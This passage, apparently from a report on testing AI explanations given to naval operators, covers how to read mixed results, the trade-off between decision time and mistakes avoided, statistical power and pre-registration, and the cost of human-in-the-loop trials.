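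The Department of Defense's manual also requires operational testers to evaluate how well users predict and interpret a system's actions, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. In the warship trial, testers could add a few contacts unlike any in the training data, such as a new kind of drone, and analyse them separately. The manual does not cover generative AI, so its procedures would not apply to a rationale written by a language model.

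### Reading mixed results

Explanations will rarely improve every measure. The same change in one measure can have several causes, so testers need to know what other evidence to look at.

| Result with explanations | Possible reason | Evidence to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong labels accepted, slower decisions | Operators use the explanations to check the labels. | Which sensor readings they opened |
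| Fewer wrong labels accepted, more right ones rejected | Operators have become suspicious of every label. | Whether they are any better at telling right labels from wrong ones |
| Faster decisions, more wrong labels accepted | Operators have stopped checking. | Sensor readings opened, and interviews |
| Improvement only on the quiet watch | Busy operators have no time to read. | Eye tracking, and radio messages answered |
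| Similar improvement with irrelevant explanations | The pause helps, not the content. | A further test with a delay and no text |

Explanations may improve decisions but slow them down. Suppose that, in 100 contacts with ten wrong labels, explanations reduce the number of wrong labels accepted from seven to five but add 3 seconds to every decision. The operator needs an extra 300 seconds to avoid two mistakes, or 150 seconds each. That time might otherwise go unused on a quiet watch, but on a busy one, if a radio message takes 5 seconds to answer, the operator could miss 30 messages for every mistake avoided.

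The trial cannot determine whether avoiding these mistakes is worth the extra time, because that depends on what the messages are about and how much harm the mistakes would do. The navy has to set a limit in advance, such as 200 seconds of an operator's time per avoided mistake on a quiet watch and 60 on a busy one. The explanations would then meet the limit on the quiet watch but not on the busy one, and the navy could show them only when the operator has time.

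If the navy sets the price after seeing the results, everyone involved will know which price produces the conclusion they want. Choosing among measures afterwards causes a similar problem. With six independent measures, each tested at the 5 per cent level, at least one will show a significant difference about 26 per cent of the time even if the explanations have no effect.

The testers must also decide before the trial how certain the result needs to be. With 18 operators per arm, an observed fall of 20 percentage points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 34 points. The explanations would almost certainly have helped, but the true fall might be smaller than the 10 points that the model statement requires. If the true fall is 20 points, the trial would need about 69 operators per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is larger than 10.

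The limit on rejecting right labels is even harder to test. If operators normally reject 5 per cent of right labels, ruling out a rise of more than 2 percentage points takes about 1,860 decisions on right labels per arm, even if all the decisions are independent. Eighteen operators judging 90 right labels each would make only 1,620. If the testers cannot run a larger trial, the navy must either accept a wider limit or agree beforehand what to do if the result is inconclusive.

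Finding no significant difference does not show that explanations had no effect. To claim that, testers need to define a range of effects too small to matter and show that the true effect very probably lies within it. Lukassen and colleagues chose a range of roughly 5 percentage points either way and required a 95 per cent probability that the effect lay inside it. When they compared the fullest display, which included the written explanation, with the plainest one, the probability was only about 35 per cent. They found no clear effect on accuracy, but could not rule out one large enough to matter.

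### Whether programmes can afford such trials

Few programmes can take 72 qualified operators off duty, and a small navy may not have that many. Simulator time is expensive, and the developer may release a new version before the testers have analysed the old one. The Department of Defense accepts that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

Before the full trial, testers can rerun the aid on altered contacts to check whether its explanations are true, then ask a few operators to predict its labels. They need not try an explanation in the simulator if it fails either test. Singh and Szajnfarber propose using simulated testbeds to find which arrangements are sensitive to changing conditions, which could help testers choose which watches to stage. Such a simulation cannot replace the operators, because its results depend on its designers' assumptions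 about people.

A programme may already have budgeted for some of the cost of a trial. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), an instruction on test planning, required developmental tests in which actual operators work through complete scenarios in a controlled environment. If a programme is running such a test anyway, randomly choosing which operators see explanations adds much less cost than a separate trial would. In its AI guidebook, the department also expects early testing of human-machine teaming to prevent costly rework, but it does not estimate the savings in that passage.

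If money is still short, testers can drop the irrelevant explanations first, then shrink the operator-alone group, which mainly provides a rough baseline. The trial still needs the label-only and explanation arms, and both watches if the aid will be used on both. If testers instead cut the number of operators to six per arm, with ten wrong labels each, the trial would detect a fall from 70 to 50 per cent only about 38 per cent of the time. The navy would then probably pay for a trial that missed a real benefit.
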